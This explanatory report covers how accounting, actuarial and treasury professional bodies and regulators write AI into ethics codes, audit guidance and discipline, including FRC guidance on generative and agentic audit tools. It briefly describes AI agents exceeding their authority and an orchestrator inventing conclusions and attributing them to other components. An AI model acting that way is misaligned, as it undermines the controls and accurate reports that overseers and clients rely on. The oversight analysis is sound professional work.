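# How accounting, actuarial and treasury professional bodies are writing AI into their standards

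## How professional bodies make rules and enforce them

Accountants, actuaries and corporate treasurers produce and check the figures that other people use to make financial decisions. Accountants record what an organisation earns, owns and owes, and some work as auditors, examining accounts that others have prepared. Actuaries put a cost on uncertain future events, mainly for insurers and pension schemes. They estimate how much an insurer must hold to pay its claims, or what a pension fund will owe its members in forty years. Corporate treasurers manage a company's cash, borrowing and exposure to interest rates and currencies.

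Investors, pensioners and lenders can rarely redo this work. They do not see the ledgers or models, and most could not judge them if they did. They rely instead on the practitioner's training, and on knowing that somebody can punish a practitioner who cuts corners. Professional bodies, standard-setting boards and public regulators oversee this training and discipline. In the 2020s they began to write artificial intelligence (AI) into their rules, guidance and courses.

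### Audit, assurance and independence

In an audit, an outside accountant examines an organisation's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning error or fraud large enough to change a reader's decision. The auditor tests samples of transactions, compares records with outside sources such as bank confirmations, and challenges management's estimates. The opinion provides what auditors call reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

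In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner assesses something against stated criteria and reports a conclusion to the people who will use it. Audit is the best-known kind, but the subject can be a set of accounts, a company's carbon emissions or, in principle, an AI system. Some engagements give only limited assurance, which means the practitioner does less work and reports with less confidence, as in an auditor's review of half-year results.

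Auditors must be independent, meaning free from interests and relationships that could bias them or make them appear biased. For example, a firm that designed a client's accounting software would be checking its own work when it audited the figures. The rules forbid some relationships even where the auditor would have behaved honestly, because readers of the accounts can't tell whether the auditor did.

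### Who writes the rules

Three kinds of organisation make or enforce the rules. A professional body is a membership organisation that admits, trains and disciplines practitioners. A standard setter is a board that writes rules for professional bodies or regulators to adopt. A public regulator supervises practitioners on behalf of the state.

| Organisation | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) | Professional body | Trains and disciplines chartered accountants; registers audit firms |
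| Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) | Professional body | Does the same for certified accountants, with members in many countries |
| American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) | Professional body | Writes an ethics code for its members and US auditing standards for private companies |
| Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) | Professional body | Qualifies and disciplines UK actuaries; sets their ethical standards |
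| Association of Corporate Treasurers (ACT) | Professional body | Runs treasury qualifications and an ethical code |
| International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) | Standard setter | Writes the international ethics code for accountants |
| International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) | Standard setter | Writes international standards for audit, assurance and firms' quality management |
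| Financial Reporting Council (FRC) | UK regulator | Supervises audit; also writes UK auditing standards and technical actuarial standards |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | US regulator | Inspects the auditors of US-listed companies and writes the standards they follow |

Some of the most detailed texts on AI come from standard setters and regulators rather than the bodies that practitioners join, so the term "professional bodies" describes the whole system only loosely.

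The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), whose members are professional bodies from around the world, backs the two international boards. Its business plan includes operational support for the foundation that houses them, under an agreement with the Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB) (IFAC, 2026). The PIOB oversees the boards, checking that each new standard went through due process and responds to the public interest before certifying it. This oversight exists presumably because accountants might write lenient rules for themselves if unsupervised.

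The FRC is legally responsible for audit regulation in the UK, but it delegates much of the work to ICAEW, ACCA and the Scottish and Irish institutes of chartered accountants, except for audits of the listed companies, banks and insurers of greatest public interest. In *The Financial Reporting Council's report on its supervision of the professional bodies* (2026), the FRC counted 3,422 registered audit firms at the end of 2025, down from 3,760 a year before, and 8,695 individuals authorised to sign audit reports. The four bodies monitored 711 firms that year, roughly one in five. The body that trains an auditor and speaks for the profession may therefore also inspect that auditor's files, and the FRC checks how well it does so.

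### From law down to syllabus

How much a text on AI matters depends a good deal on its type, and law has the most force. In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 reserves statutory audits for firms that a recognised body has authorised, and US securities law gives the PCAOB its powers.

Standards rank below law and set out what a practitioner must do on an engagement. National law or a regulator often gives them legal effect. They are slow to make because a board must publish a draft, take comments, vote and obtain certification. The IAASB consulted on a new audit evidence standard in 2022, paused the project and restarted it in December 2024. As of April 2026, the PIOB (2026) expected the project to finish in 2027.

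An ethics code covers a member's conduct in all professional work, not only in audits. It binds members of any body that has adopted it as firmly as a standard does, but it ranks one level lower because its authority usually comes from membership rather than statute. In the accountants' code, R marks a requirement and A marks application material, which explains how to meet the requirement.

Guidance and staff publications are non-authoritative, meaning they explain existing rules but don't add new ones. Staff publications carry less weight than guidance because the board has not voted for them. The PIOB describes the IAASB's non-authoritative material as voluntary and "not enforceable". Such material also skips public consultation and certification, which makes it faster to publish and therefore attractive when the technology changes every few months. In December 2025, the IAASB chose non-authoritative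 material for its advice on how audit firms should manage new technology. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it* reports that IESBA also plans AI guidance and, for now, no further changes to its code. The PIOB accepted the case for speed, but it also wants oversight to ensure that guidance does not replace standard setting where a standard is needed.

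That worry seems well founded, but guidance still has some force. A tribunal deciding what the profession could reasonably expect of a member may well look at what the profession had published at the time.

A syllabus binds only candidates who have not yet passed, but it reaches every new entrant, while a guidance note may not reach them all. UK bodies awarded 2,940 audit qualifications in 2025, and they have told the FRC that auditors who qualify in 2030 will need AI and digital literacy.

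### One rule, from the board to the tribunal

In 2023 IESBA revised its code to address technology. One new requirement, paragraph R320.11, applies to accountants in public practice, who serve clients rather than an employer. According to ICAEW's *The impact of technology* (2025), it requires accountants who intend to use the output of technology in professional work to determine whether that use is appropriate for the intended purpose. The revisions cover every technology, so the rule applies to both chatbots and spreadsheets.

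The rule bound no individual accountant on the day IESBA issued it. IESBA has no members and cannot discipline anyone, and the law firm Mills & Reeve points out that IESBA's code does not apply directly to ICAEW's members. The code reaches accountants through IFAC's member bodies. IFAC's *Statements of Membership Obligations (SMOs) 1-7 (Revised)* (2026) requires each body to take steps to get the latest code adopted and implemented in its country. Adoption means deciding that the international text suits national conditions and then giving it effect through national requirements or law. Implementation is the work that follows, such as training and publicity.

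Where a government or another authority controls the rules, the professional body's duty is only to use its "best endeavors", which IFAC defines as doing everything it reasonably could. IFAC says members "should" not apply national codes that are less stringent than IESBA's text. It reserves "shall" for binding requirements, but its preface describes this point as a requirement too. A body that falls short and cannot give a satisfactory explanation may be suspended or removed from IFAC. The 2026 version of the obligations took effect on 1 April, and IFAC's *Key Revisions to the Statements of Membership Obligations (SMOs) 2026* (2026) lists only editorial changes to the parts on ethics and discipline.

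ICAEW's Council approved the new code on 26 March 2025, and ICAEW (2025) gave members until 1 July to prepare. The Scottish institute had used the revisions since 1 January, so for six months a specific rule on technology applied to Scottish chartered accountants but not English ones. A country can also substitute its own text when it adopts a code. Accountants who audit under UK standards, for example, follow the FRC's Ethical Standard on independence instead of the matching part of ICAEW's code.

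Suppose an ICAEW member gives a client a tax calculation from an untested AI tool, the figure is wrong, and the client complains. Under ICAEW's *Disciplinary Bye-laws* (2026), the Conduct Department investigates and can demand documents; failure to supply them in time is itself a ground for discipline. The Conduct Committee then decides whether to send the case to a Tribunal, whose decision can be appealed to an Appeal Panel. The parties can also settle if a member of the Tribunals Committee approves the terms.

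The most likely charges would be misconduct or professional incompetence. Except where conduct brings discredit on the profession, both require the member to have fallen "significantly short" of the standards that others could reasonably expect. One careless use of a tool might not meet that threshold, but repeated careless use probably would.

Under IFAC's obligations, disciplinary tribunals must include non-accountants as well as accountants, and nobody may both investigate a case and judge it. Where local law allows, the available sanctions should range from a reprimand or fine to loss of the professional title and expulsion. Nobody can bring a charge against software, and the FRC found that the professional bodies' guidance consistently holds people accountable and does not let them delegate that accountability to an automated tool.

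Members can be slow to adapt to a new rule. In 2023, ICAEW introduced new regulations on continuing professional development, the training that members must keep up after they qualify. When it checked the records of auditors with signing authority in 2024, 3 out of 200 fell short of the requirements. In 2025, 29 out of 150 did. The FRC attributed part of the rise to members who may not have familiarised themselves with the new regulations. It also found that some disciplinary cases had overrun the bodies' own time targets, and it required the worst-affected bodies to produce action plans. A rule on AI that came into force in July 2025 has had little time to change how members work, and even less to lead to tribunal decisions.

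### Where the rules stop

Members of professional bodies can be disciplined for work they do in ordinary company jobs. In its *Annual Enforcement Review 2026*, the FRC reported settlements with five senior accountants at Carillion, a construction and services company that collapsed in 2018, over misconduct in preparing financial information. They were not Carillion's auditors, but the FRC could pursue them because they belonged to a professional body. The Institute for Government, a think tank, explains that the FRC has no power to investigate or punish people who do not belong to one, including company directors. In January 2026 the government dropped a bill to reform audit regulation, though ICAEW's *Government abandons audit reform bill* quotes a promise in an official letter to give the FRC "a proper statutory footing" when parliamentary time allows.

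The FRC oversees the actuaries' professional body, the IFoA, under a voluntary memorandum of understanding rather than a statute. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, decided in October 2025 to keep this arrangement and released the related letters on 27 November 2026. According to *Treasury rules out statutory regulation of actuaries and keeps FRC in charge* (Wraight, 2026), the FRC will continue to set technical standards for all IFoA members, oversee the institute and run discipline in public interest cases, while the IFoA sets ethical standards.

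The institute welcomed the outcome in its *UK review of actuarial regulation*, saying that legislation might have raised costs and hurt the profession's competitiveness. It had earlier warned, according to Actuarial Post's *IFoA welcomes proposals on a regulatory regime for actuaries*, that badly designed regulation could bind IFoA members but miss non-members "who are undertaking the same work". The voluntary arrangement leaves that gap open. A data scientist who never joined the IFoA can build an insurance pricing model without answering to the institute or following the FRC's actuarial standards, though the insurer still answers to financial regulators.

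Treasurers are the least regulated of the three professions. Nobody needs a licence to manage a company's cash, and no public regulator supervises treasurers as a profession, so the ACT's code applies only to those who choose to join.

### Three ways AI enters the work

A member's use of AI raises questions about the member's own competence, confidentiality and supervision of the tool. An auditor might have a language model read several thousand leases and pick out unusual terms, or a treasurer might use one to forecast cash. IESBA's *Technology* page already includes agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal over several steps with some autonomy, among the tools that firms are adopting.

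Practitioners have to deal with a client's use of AI even if they use none themselves. If a bank estimates its loan losses with a machine-learning model, the auditor needs to understand the model well enough to judge the estimate. The PIOB treats both AI in the client's reporting and AI in the auditor's procedures as sources of new risk to the credibility of financial information.

A company might also ask a practitioner to report on whether its AI system itself meets a published set of criteria. This differs from a financial audit. The bank's auditor checks whether the loss figure is right, and considers whether the model treats borrowers fairly only if that affects the accounts, for instance through a likely fine.

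The largest questions about examining AI concern frontier systems, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the products that run on them. A few companies develop these models, and very many organisations use them. A central authority could oversee them by testing models and supervising their developers. Another option is a distributed oversight layer, in which many independent professionals with enforceable duties would together check how organisations build and use AI. No single professional would see the whole. An auditor would examine a bank's loan model, an actuary an insurer's pricing, and an assurance practitioner a developer's account of its own safety testing.

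## The accountants' code of ethics and its application to AI

IESBA's international code of ethics (the IESBA Code) covers accountants in every kind of work, from auditing a bank to preparing a factory's budget. It has no separate part for AI. Accountants who use, buy or build AI systems follow the same principles that apply to the rest of their work, along with some provisions on technology that IESBA added in 2023.

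### Five principles and a procedure

The Code has five fundamental principles. The definitions below come from the *AI Hub*, a website of the Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), through which ICAEW, ACCA and three other UK and Irish bodies work together. The last column gives an invented example of a breach of each principle.

| Principle | What it requires | How an accountant using AI might breach it |
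|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Be straightforward and honest; have no knowing association with materially false, misleading or reckless information | Sends out a report without checking figures that a chatbot made up |
| Objectivity | Exercise judgement free from bias, conflicts of interest and undue reliance on people, organisations or technology | Accepts a model's answer although the ledger contradicts it |
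| Professional competence and due care | Keep knowledge and skill at the level the work needs; act diligently and follow technical standards | Runs a forecasting tool without knowing what data it needs |
| Confidentiality | Respect the confidentiality of information acquired through work | Pastes a client's payroll into a public chatbot |
| Professional behaviour | Obey the law, act consistently with the profession's duty to the public and avoid discrediting it | Files a tax appeal that cites non-existent cases |

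These principles are too broad to settle most cases on their own, so accountants must also apply the conceptual framework, under which they identify threats to the principles, evaluate them, and address any that exceed an acceptable level. They judge what is acceptable by asking whether a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that they were complying, rather than by relying on confidence in their own honesty.

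The Code sorts threats into five types, and CCAB's *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a consultation draft, gives an AI example for each. A self-interest threat arises when accountants stand to gain, for instance by using an AI tool that cuts costs but lowers quality. A self-review threat arises when they judge their own work, such as a system they helped to design. An advocacy threat arises when they promote a client's position too far, perhaps with AI-generated forecasts that overstate its performance. A familiarity threat usually comes from closeness to a client, but CCAB extends it to excessive trust in a system that the firm helped to make. An intimidation threat arises when accountants are put under pressure, for example by a manager who wants prompts that will produce a particular answer or sets a deadline too short for anyone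 to check the output.

An accountant can address a threat by removing its cause, by applying a safeguard that reduces it enough, or by turning down the work. Suppose a finance manager chose her company's new forecasting model and now has to tell the board how well it performs. She could hand the report to a colleague with no stake in the purchase, which removes the self-review threat. She could also write it herself and have the colleague check her figures, which only reduces the threat.

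This procedure depends on accountants noticing threats and acting on them. They must therefore have what the Code calls an inquiring mind, which CCAB describes as considering the source, relevance and sufficiency of information and staying alert to the need for further investigation. They also need the strength of character to act appropriately under pressure, even to their own disadvantage. Accountants may need both qualities to report that an AI system does not work when their employer has just spent millions on it.

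### The 2023 technology revisions

IESBA issued its technology revisions on 11 April 2023. According to IESBA's *Final Pronouncement* (2023), they cover future technologies as far as possible. Most of the revisions took effect on 15 December 2024. The changes to the independence rules apply to audits and reviews of periods beginning on or after that date, so for a company that reports by calendar year, they first covered the 2025 accounts. IESBA reissued the text on 30 May 2023 with some new paragraph numbers, so older commentary may cite the same provisions under different numbers.

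South Africa's Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA) added IESBA's revisions to its code for registered auditors in November 2023 (IRBA, *Final Pronouncement*, 2023), more than a year before ICAS, the Scottish institute, and ICAEW brought them into force. The ICAS code is "substantively based" on IESBA's (Buttery, *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI*, 2026), so IESBA's explanations are relevant to ICAS members too. Australian accountants follow APES 110, a national code that the Accounting Professional and Ethical Standards Board (APESB) builds on IESBA's text.

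Tax advisers often have a further code to follow. Several UK bodies share one, Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT), which uses the same five principles, so those principles also govern a tax adviser's use of AI. Like the accountants' bodies, Australia's Tax Practitioners Board, a public regulator, explained how its existing code applies when practitioners use AI, in guidance finalised in July 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *TPB publishes finalised guidance on AI for tax practitioners*).

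Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over human reasoning even when the output is unreliable. The Code covered it before the technology revisions, and paragraph 120.12 A2 lists it among the biases to watch for when exercising professional judgement. CCAB's draft adds that accountants should scrupulously check any sources an AI tool quotes and consider how a prompt's wording may slant the answer.

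A warning alone may do little, because someone who has read three hundred accurate AI summaries in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. The Code leaves accountants and their firms to design a check that still works when that happens.

Competence includes staying aware of technology at a level relevant to the accountant's own work. An accountant who prepares small-company tax returns therefore needs to know less about machine learning than one who audits a bank's loan model. Accountants must also explain to clients the implications of any limitations in their service, and CCAB points out that this includes limitations of technology. For example, an accountant who values a business with an AI tool that handles unusual assets badly should tell the client about that weakness.

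**Confidentiality across the data lifecycle.** Accountants must take appropriate action to protect confidential information at every stage, from collection through use, transfer and storage to lawful destruction. For an AI tool, this covers the prompt, any copy the vendor keeps and any model the vendor later trains on the information. Information stays confidential even after it has leaked, so an accountant cannot enter a client's hacked files into a model on the grounds that anybody can download them.

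The Code also forbids accountants to use confidential information improperly to benefit their firm or a third party. A large firm holds data from thousands of clients and may want to train its own models on that data. It can do so only if it has a legal or professional duty or right to use the data, or if the client authorises the use and no law prohibits it.

Paragraph 114.3 A3 mentions the development of products or technology as a reason for seeking authorisation. The FRC understands this to cover both original records and synthetic data, meaning artificial records that a firm derives from real ones. Under a narrower reading, a firm could generate artificial ledgers from its clients' books and train a model on them without seeking authorisation.

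**Relying on a tool's output.** Requirement R320.11, on whether a tool's output suits its intended purpose, has a counterpart in R220.8 for accountants who work in business. When they intend to use the output of technology to prepare or present information, R220.8 requires them to use professional judgement to decide what steps to take first. The application material lists factors to weigh, and CCAB includes among them the organisation's oversight of the tool's design, maintenance and updates, the controls over who can use it, and the quality of the inputs and of the decisions people make in using it. Accountants should also consider whether their position in the organisation allows them to find these things out.

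That last point may be the most useful one for AI. A junior accountant at a supermarket chain might receive a stock valuation from a model that head office bought and an outside vendor runs, and find that nobody can tell her when the vendor last changed the model. Under the Code, her ignorance matters because it gives her less reason to rely on the figure.

The firmest of these provisions, on audit independence, bars auditors from assuming management responsibility for an audit client, which means making decisions that belong to the people who run it, such as whom to hire or which suppliers to pay. Paragraph 400.21 A1 confirms that the ban applies when the auditor uses technology in work for the client, whatever the nature or extent of that use, so a firm cannot avoid it by arguing that software made the decision.

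### Seven characteristics of technology

IESBA next set out to explain these provisions. It describes its approach as having three pillars: the revised Code, a permanent expert group and practical guidance. On 15 July 2026 its staff released a publication on emerging technologies, including AI, blockchain-style ledgers, quantum computing and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed clerical steps). IESBA (2026) described it as the start of a series. As a staff publication, it adds no requirements.

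The staff organised their analysis around seven characteristics that a technology may have. Buttery (2026) explains in *IESBA issues guidance on the ethical implications of emerging technologies* that individual products change quickly, but the characteristics that matter for ethics stay fairly constant.

ICAEW's *Seven ways technology can challenge ethics* (2026) describes features of AI that can make it harder to act ethically. Opacity makes it harder to spot the errors and assumptions inside a system. Non-determinism means that identical inputs may produce different outputs, so an accountant learns less from testing a prompt once than from testing a spreadsheet formula once. Data dependence means that the quality of the output depends on the quality of the data. "Perpetual adaptivity" means that a system adjusts its behaviour in response to feedback or changing conditions, and autonomy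 means that it operates with little human oversight.

The speed and scale of AI increase the effect of any mistake. An AI agent that misunderstands a tax rule could get thousands of returns wrong overnight, whereas a clerk with the same misunderstanding might get a few dozen wrong before somebody notices.

IESBA's staff want accountants to assess whole systems as well as individual tools, because a firm may combine a language model with cloud storage, data analytics and process automation, and the combination may be harder to understand than any of its parts. They also want accountants to repeat the assessment, because a tool may become unsuitable even if the accountant keeps using it in the same way. A model's predictions can become less accurate over time (model drift), and a supplier may change its software without telling customers exactly what it changed.

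The seven characteristics are useful for finding threats but less useful for ranking them, because most apply to any agent that runs on a large language model, whether it sorts emails or pays suppliers. The accountant still has to work out how much opacity or autonomy is acceptable for a particular job.

IESBA said its next publication would deal specifically with AI. *Ethics is not the constraint on AI assurance. It is the foundation* (Peres Jorge, 2026), a talk the board's communications director gave to accounting academics in May, had already listed a dedicated AI publication for 2026. The publication does not appear to have come out by early December.

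### The CCAB's draft statement

British and Irish accountants already have a more specific statement in draft, which the CCAB published in June 2026 for all professional accountants, in practice or in business. In late July, the latest date for which its status is clear, it was still a draft and the CCAB was collecting comments through an online survey. ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* nevertheless groups it with the FRC's guidance on AI in audits as a source of "key regulatory expectations". That description seems too strong for a consultation draft from an umbrella group with no regulatory powers of its own.

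Parts of the statement bind members anyway because they restate the Code. The clearest case is the duty to refuse or stop work when accountants cannot eliminate a threat or reduce it to an acceptable level. For AI, this could mean abandoning a tool halfway through an engagement because nobody can establish whether its results are reliable, even if returning to manual work costs the firm its profit on the job.

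CCAB suggests internal controls, outside assessments of an AI tool and staff training as possible safeguards. Training is the weakest of these, because under the Code a safeguard is an action that effectively reduces a particular threat, and a general course on AI ethics may not do that.

CCAB advises accountants to tell clients how they use AI on an engagement and to state this clearly in the engagement letter, the contract that sets out the work. It bases this advice on the principle of integrity. The advice goes further than the Code's duty to explain limitations, because it applies even when the tool works well. Clients might reasonably want to know, if only because they may be charged for hours that nobody worked. However, a firm could follow the advice by putting a vague sentence about "technology, including AI" in every engagement letter, which would tell clients little.

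The draft is stricter still on confidentiality. CCAB says that accountants should never put client data or other sensitive data into an AI tool without specific consent, particularly where the tool may retain it for training. Read literally, this applies even when a firm uses a secure tool on its own servers to do that client's work. But the Code does not normally require separate permission to use a client's information in serving that client, and CCAB's practical tips recommend secure business tools without mentioning consent. CCAB could clarify in the final version whether this use requires specific consent.

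CCAB says accountants may delegate tasks to AI agents but remain responsible for the outcome. Any agent must operate within a framework of "constrained autonomy" that the accountant defines. CCAB does not specify what the constraints should be. An accountant might, for example, let an agent match supplier invoices to orders and draft payments, but not release money or change a supplier's bank details.

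The draft also covers agents that exceed their authority. Accountants should make sure their systems have appropriate safeguards, which "may include" kill switches, and should monitor agents closely enough to intervene when one exceeds its limits. A kill switch alone would be of little use against an agent that makes hundreds of entries a minute, since the damage might be done before anyone used it. Limits on what the agent can do are probably more important. CCAB acknowledges that people may find it difficult to trace how an agent reached a decision, which also makes it harder to establish what went wrong.

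Elsewhere in the draft, CCAB tells accountants to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who directs, authorises or reviews what the system does. It is unclear how to reconcile this with agents that act with limited human intervention. One answer would be for a person to approve every payment above a certain amount and review a sample of the rest.

A model card is a document in which a developer describes an AI model's intended uses, performance and limitations. CCAB wants accountants to challenge vendors to supply cards that specify risks and biases. A firm with thousands of staff can make this a condition of buying, but a sole practitioner with a monthly subscription can only choose another product or use the tool for less important work. Even a good card for the underlying model may contain little information about the accounting product that another company has built on it.

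CCAB drafted the statement partly with AI and says so in the foreword. Its ethics group gave several AI tools an initial draft, links to the Code and other professional guidance, and an earlier CCAB statement on sanctions as a template. The group ran some prompts more than once, combined parts of the results and revised the combined text. Technical specialists at the member bodies then checked it. The group said it used AI because doing so would generate discussion.

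CCAB discloses more than many organisations would, but it falls short of its own advice. The draft encourages openness about the tools, the prompts and how much the output was relied on, but CCAB does not name the tools or reproduce the prompts. CCAB also missed a typo in the published text, which warns that agents should not "beach" the principles of professional behaviour.

CCAB has also drafted six fictional case studies. The main characters include a finance director whose chief executive wants to explore AI, an accountant in a government department that uses AI to help allocate resources, and a partner at a Big Four firm building its own language model. The partner's case concerns synthetic client data, the practice for which the FRC thinks firms need authorisation. To choose realistic topics, CCAB used anonymised data about how people use AI tools, sorted by the occupational tasks listed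 in a US government database. An AI tool then wrote some of the cases, and the ethics group revised them.

### Selling an AI agent to an audit client

To illustrate the Code's provisions on audit clients, suppose an accounting firm audits a manufacturer and also wants to sell it an AI agent that would read suppliers' invoices, match them to orders, record them in the ledger and pay them.

The firm should first consider the ban on assuming management responsibility, because no safeguard can make a breach acceptable. Deciding which suppliers to pay is management's job. If the firm configures and operates an agent that makes this decision on its own, the firm has in effect taken over part of the manufacturer's management. CCAB identifies this risk for agents that make autonomous decisions on an audit client's behalf, and says the client must remain responsible for all management decisions and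 for overseeing the system.

So the firm would have to redesign the arrangement. The manufacturer's staff could set the rules for approving invoices, decide doubtful cases, release the payments and have the power to switch the agent off. They would need enough skill to do this properly. If an employee clicks "approve" on two thousand payments every Friday without looking at them, the manufacturer has only nominal control, and an outsider could reasonably conclude that the auditor's product runs the process.

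The next threat is self-review, because the agent creates entries in the ledger that the firm's auditors will later test. If the agent puts machinery repairs in the wrong account, the auditors may be slow to spot the pattern, or reluctant to report a fault in their own firm's product.

The Code prohibits a firm from providing a service to an audit client that is a public interest entity if the service might create a self-review threat. Public interest entities include listed companies, banks and insurers, so the firm cannot sell this agent to the manufacturer if the manufacturer's shares trade on a stock exchange.

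For a private manufacturer, the firm can evaluate the threat by looking at how much of the accounts depends on the agent and how closely the manufacturer supervises it. The firm could then keep the people who supply the agent off the audit team and have an accountant involved in neither job review the audit work on payments. If the agent records nearly all of the manufacturer's spending, these safeguards may well be too weak, and the firm should give up either the sale or the audit.

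The fee also creates a self-interest threat. An annual subscription gives the firm a reason to keep the manufacturer happy, and criticism of the agent in an audit report could put off other buyers. Finally, the firm has to repeat the analysis when the agent changes. If an update let the agent negotiate payment terms with suppliers, the firm would have to consider again whether it was taking on a management responsibility, even if the contract stayed the same.

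In the UK, auditors would work through the FRC's Ethical Standard. On 16 November 2026 the FRC published non-authoritative guidance on a milder version of the problem, in which auditors share insights from AI with the companies they audit, or give those companies access to the technology to generate their own. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, lists four threats in the guidance: management, self-review, self-interest and familiarity.

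The FRC is concerned about self-interest because an auditor who shows a client impressive technology that the client lacks may seem to be advertising for future work. Regular advice on subjects unrelated to the audit may also make the auditor look too close to management. Under the guidance, however, reporting what auditing standards require, such as a weakness in the company's controls, does not threaten independence, and auditors need not document a formal assessment of every insight.

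Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, reports that the risk is greater where the work behind an insight is not part of the audit. Selling an agent that runs a client's payments is much further from the audit than sharing an observation about those payments, so a firm that struggles to meet the FRC's guidance on insights should expect more difficulty with an agent. Staff at IESBA and the APESB have also published joint guidance with three examples of technology services for audit clients.

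### Neutral rules and professional judgement

There is a strong practical argument for IESBA's choice to write rules for technology in general. The revisions took twenty months to come into force internationally, and longer for ICAEW's members. A rule written specifically for chatbots in early 2023 would have needed rewriting for agents before many accountants had begun to follow it, whereas a rule about "the output of technology" covered agents without amendment. The general wording also means a firm cannot avoid the rule by arguing that its software is not really AI, and an accountant who relies on a broken spreadsheet can do as much damage as one who relies on a broken model.

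Professional bodies have generally agreed. In their response to IESBA's consultation, ACCA and Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand (2022) judged that the fundamental principles were "sufficiently robust" for technology and that each existing category of threat could apply to it. Chartered Accountants Worldwide similarly argues that a code built on principles does not need rewriting whenever a new tool arrives. These bodies represent the people whom stricter rules would burden, so their support is weaker evidence than an independent review would be. But the agent example suggests that they are right about the categories, because the main risks in that sale readily fit the existing threats.

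One objection to the Code is that its rules leave too much to judgement once an accountant has identified a threat. IESBA's staff expect accountants to have "sufficient understanding" of a technology to decide whether to rely on it, but the Code does not specify what counts as sufficient. If accountants must be able to fully explain why a large language model produced a particular answer, they cannot rely on these models at all, because nobody can do that, not even the companies that built them. If they need to know how often a model gets similar tasks right, any accountant who tests it carefully can qualify.

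Peres Jorge acknowledged the problem in his May talk. He called the meaning of competence in each context "the open challenge" and listed sufficient understanding first among six questions that IESBA could not answer alone. He also said that, according to the board's technology experts, adoption was outpacing professional understanding. He was worried about independence too, because some regulators were considering looser rules for firms that supply technology and then give assurance on what it produces. According to his slides, technology multiplies threats to independence rather than neutralising them.

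Vague standards are also hard to enforce. Two firms could examine the same tool, reach opposite conclusions about whether to use it, and both comply if each exercised its judgement properly. The person deciding will often have a reason to approve the tool, because it saves money or the firm has already paid for it. Auditors seem to want more help. The FRC wrote its November guidance after auditors asked how to apply its Ethical Standard in particular situations, often ones involving technology.

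Still, the objection is to vagueness, and a rule can be neutral about technology without being vague. The ban on assuming management responsibility applies to every technology and leaves a firm little room to argue. IESBA could write a similarly strict rule on reliance without mentioning AI. For example, it could require accountants to test a sample of any tool's output before they depend on it, and to record the errors they find. This would require amending the Code, which the promised AI publication cannot do.

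## UK guidance on generative and agentic AI in audits

The FRC offers UK audit firms more specific advice on testing and checking AI tools. It published its first guidance on the subject on 26 June 2025, together with a review of how the six largest firms approve their tools. Its longer *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published on 30 March 2026, covers tools that contain large language models, including agentic ones. According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, current and potential uses range from translating documents to automating whole audit procedures.

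None of this guidance adds requirements. In *AI in audit* (2025), the FRC assured firms that it would still assess them only against auditing and quality management standards. It announced the 2026 guidance in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describing it as the first from any audit regulator and as a way to codify good practice, not a response to faulty audits.

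The FRC also called the guidance a conceptual foundation for its future work, so firms have reason to take it seriously. *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a note by regulatory lawyers at Kingsley Napley, advises firms to compare their own practices with the guidance.

### Three risks to audit quality

The FRC divides the risks into three categories. Deficient output means the tool gets something wrong. Misuse of output means the output is correct but the auditor misunderstands or misapplies it. Non-compliant methodology means the firm tells its auditors to use the tool in a way that does not meet auditing standards, so the audit falls short even though everyone followed instructions.

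As an example of misuse, the FRC describes a tool that checks contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract might not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

Methodology is harder to judge because AI tools produce an unfamiliar kind of evidence. Auditors would test a sample of a company's contracts. An AI tool may read all of them but provide less conclusive evidence about each one. The FRC accepts that firms may have no way to compare the two approaches numerically. It does not expect an AI procedure to be as persuasive as the one it replaces, as long as the firm does not overstate what the procedure shows and the audit as a whole meets the standards.

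Most of the guidance concerns deficient output, and the FRC lists five kinds. A language model summarising a company's loan agreement could, for example, invent a repayment date (a hallucination), leave out the bank's right to demand early repayment (an omission) or present a strict borrowing limit as a target (a distortion). It could also conclude that the company is within the limit when the figures show otherwise (faulty reasoning), or give two different interest rates (an inconsistency).

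The FRC traces these faults to four limitations of language models. The models reproduce patterns in language without truly understanding it, depend on their training data, can learn only a finite number of patterns, and can process only a limited amount of text at once. Researchers disagree about whether models understand anything, but the FRC's practical advice would make sense either way.

Users can cause deficient output too. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's internal controls one by one and then combine the results. The auditor does not ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so it may rate the controls as a whole too highly.

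### Drifting goals and growing errors

An agentic tool usually has several components, such as a document reader, a search engine and one or more language models. One model often acts as the orchestrator, which interprets the auditor's goal, plans the work, combines the results and decides whether to repeat a step. The FRC considers how each of these jobs could go wrong. For example, the orchestrator may overlook part of the goal or plan work that cannot achieve it. It may also invent a conclusion and attribute it to another component.

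The orchestrator can also drift from its goal during the work. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the system may compress earlier text, including the auditor's original instruction, to make room. Each compression can change the meaning slightly.

In an invented example, an auditor asks whether any customers have the right to return goods after the year end. After being compressed several times, the instruction becomes "check returns after the year end", and the orchestrator tells the other components to count the goods that customers sent back. The final report may give an accurate count without answering the auditor's question.

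Small errors can also grow as one component passes its output to the next, which the FRC calls amplification. Suppose a document reader misreads late December delivery dates on a few scanned invoices as early January. A second component concludes that the company recorded those sales a year too early. A third finds several such sales and reports that the company may be inflating its revenue. Information can also become distorted as it passes between components, even when each one works properly.

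Designers can reduce these risks by having the system record the original goal and the main intermediate results, and test the final output against that goal. The FRC also suggests placing checks early and removing unnecessary steps. A firm can go further and fix the work plan in advance instead of letting the orchestrator write it, though this makes the tool less flexible.

### Four kinds of mitigation

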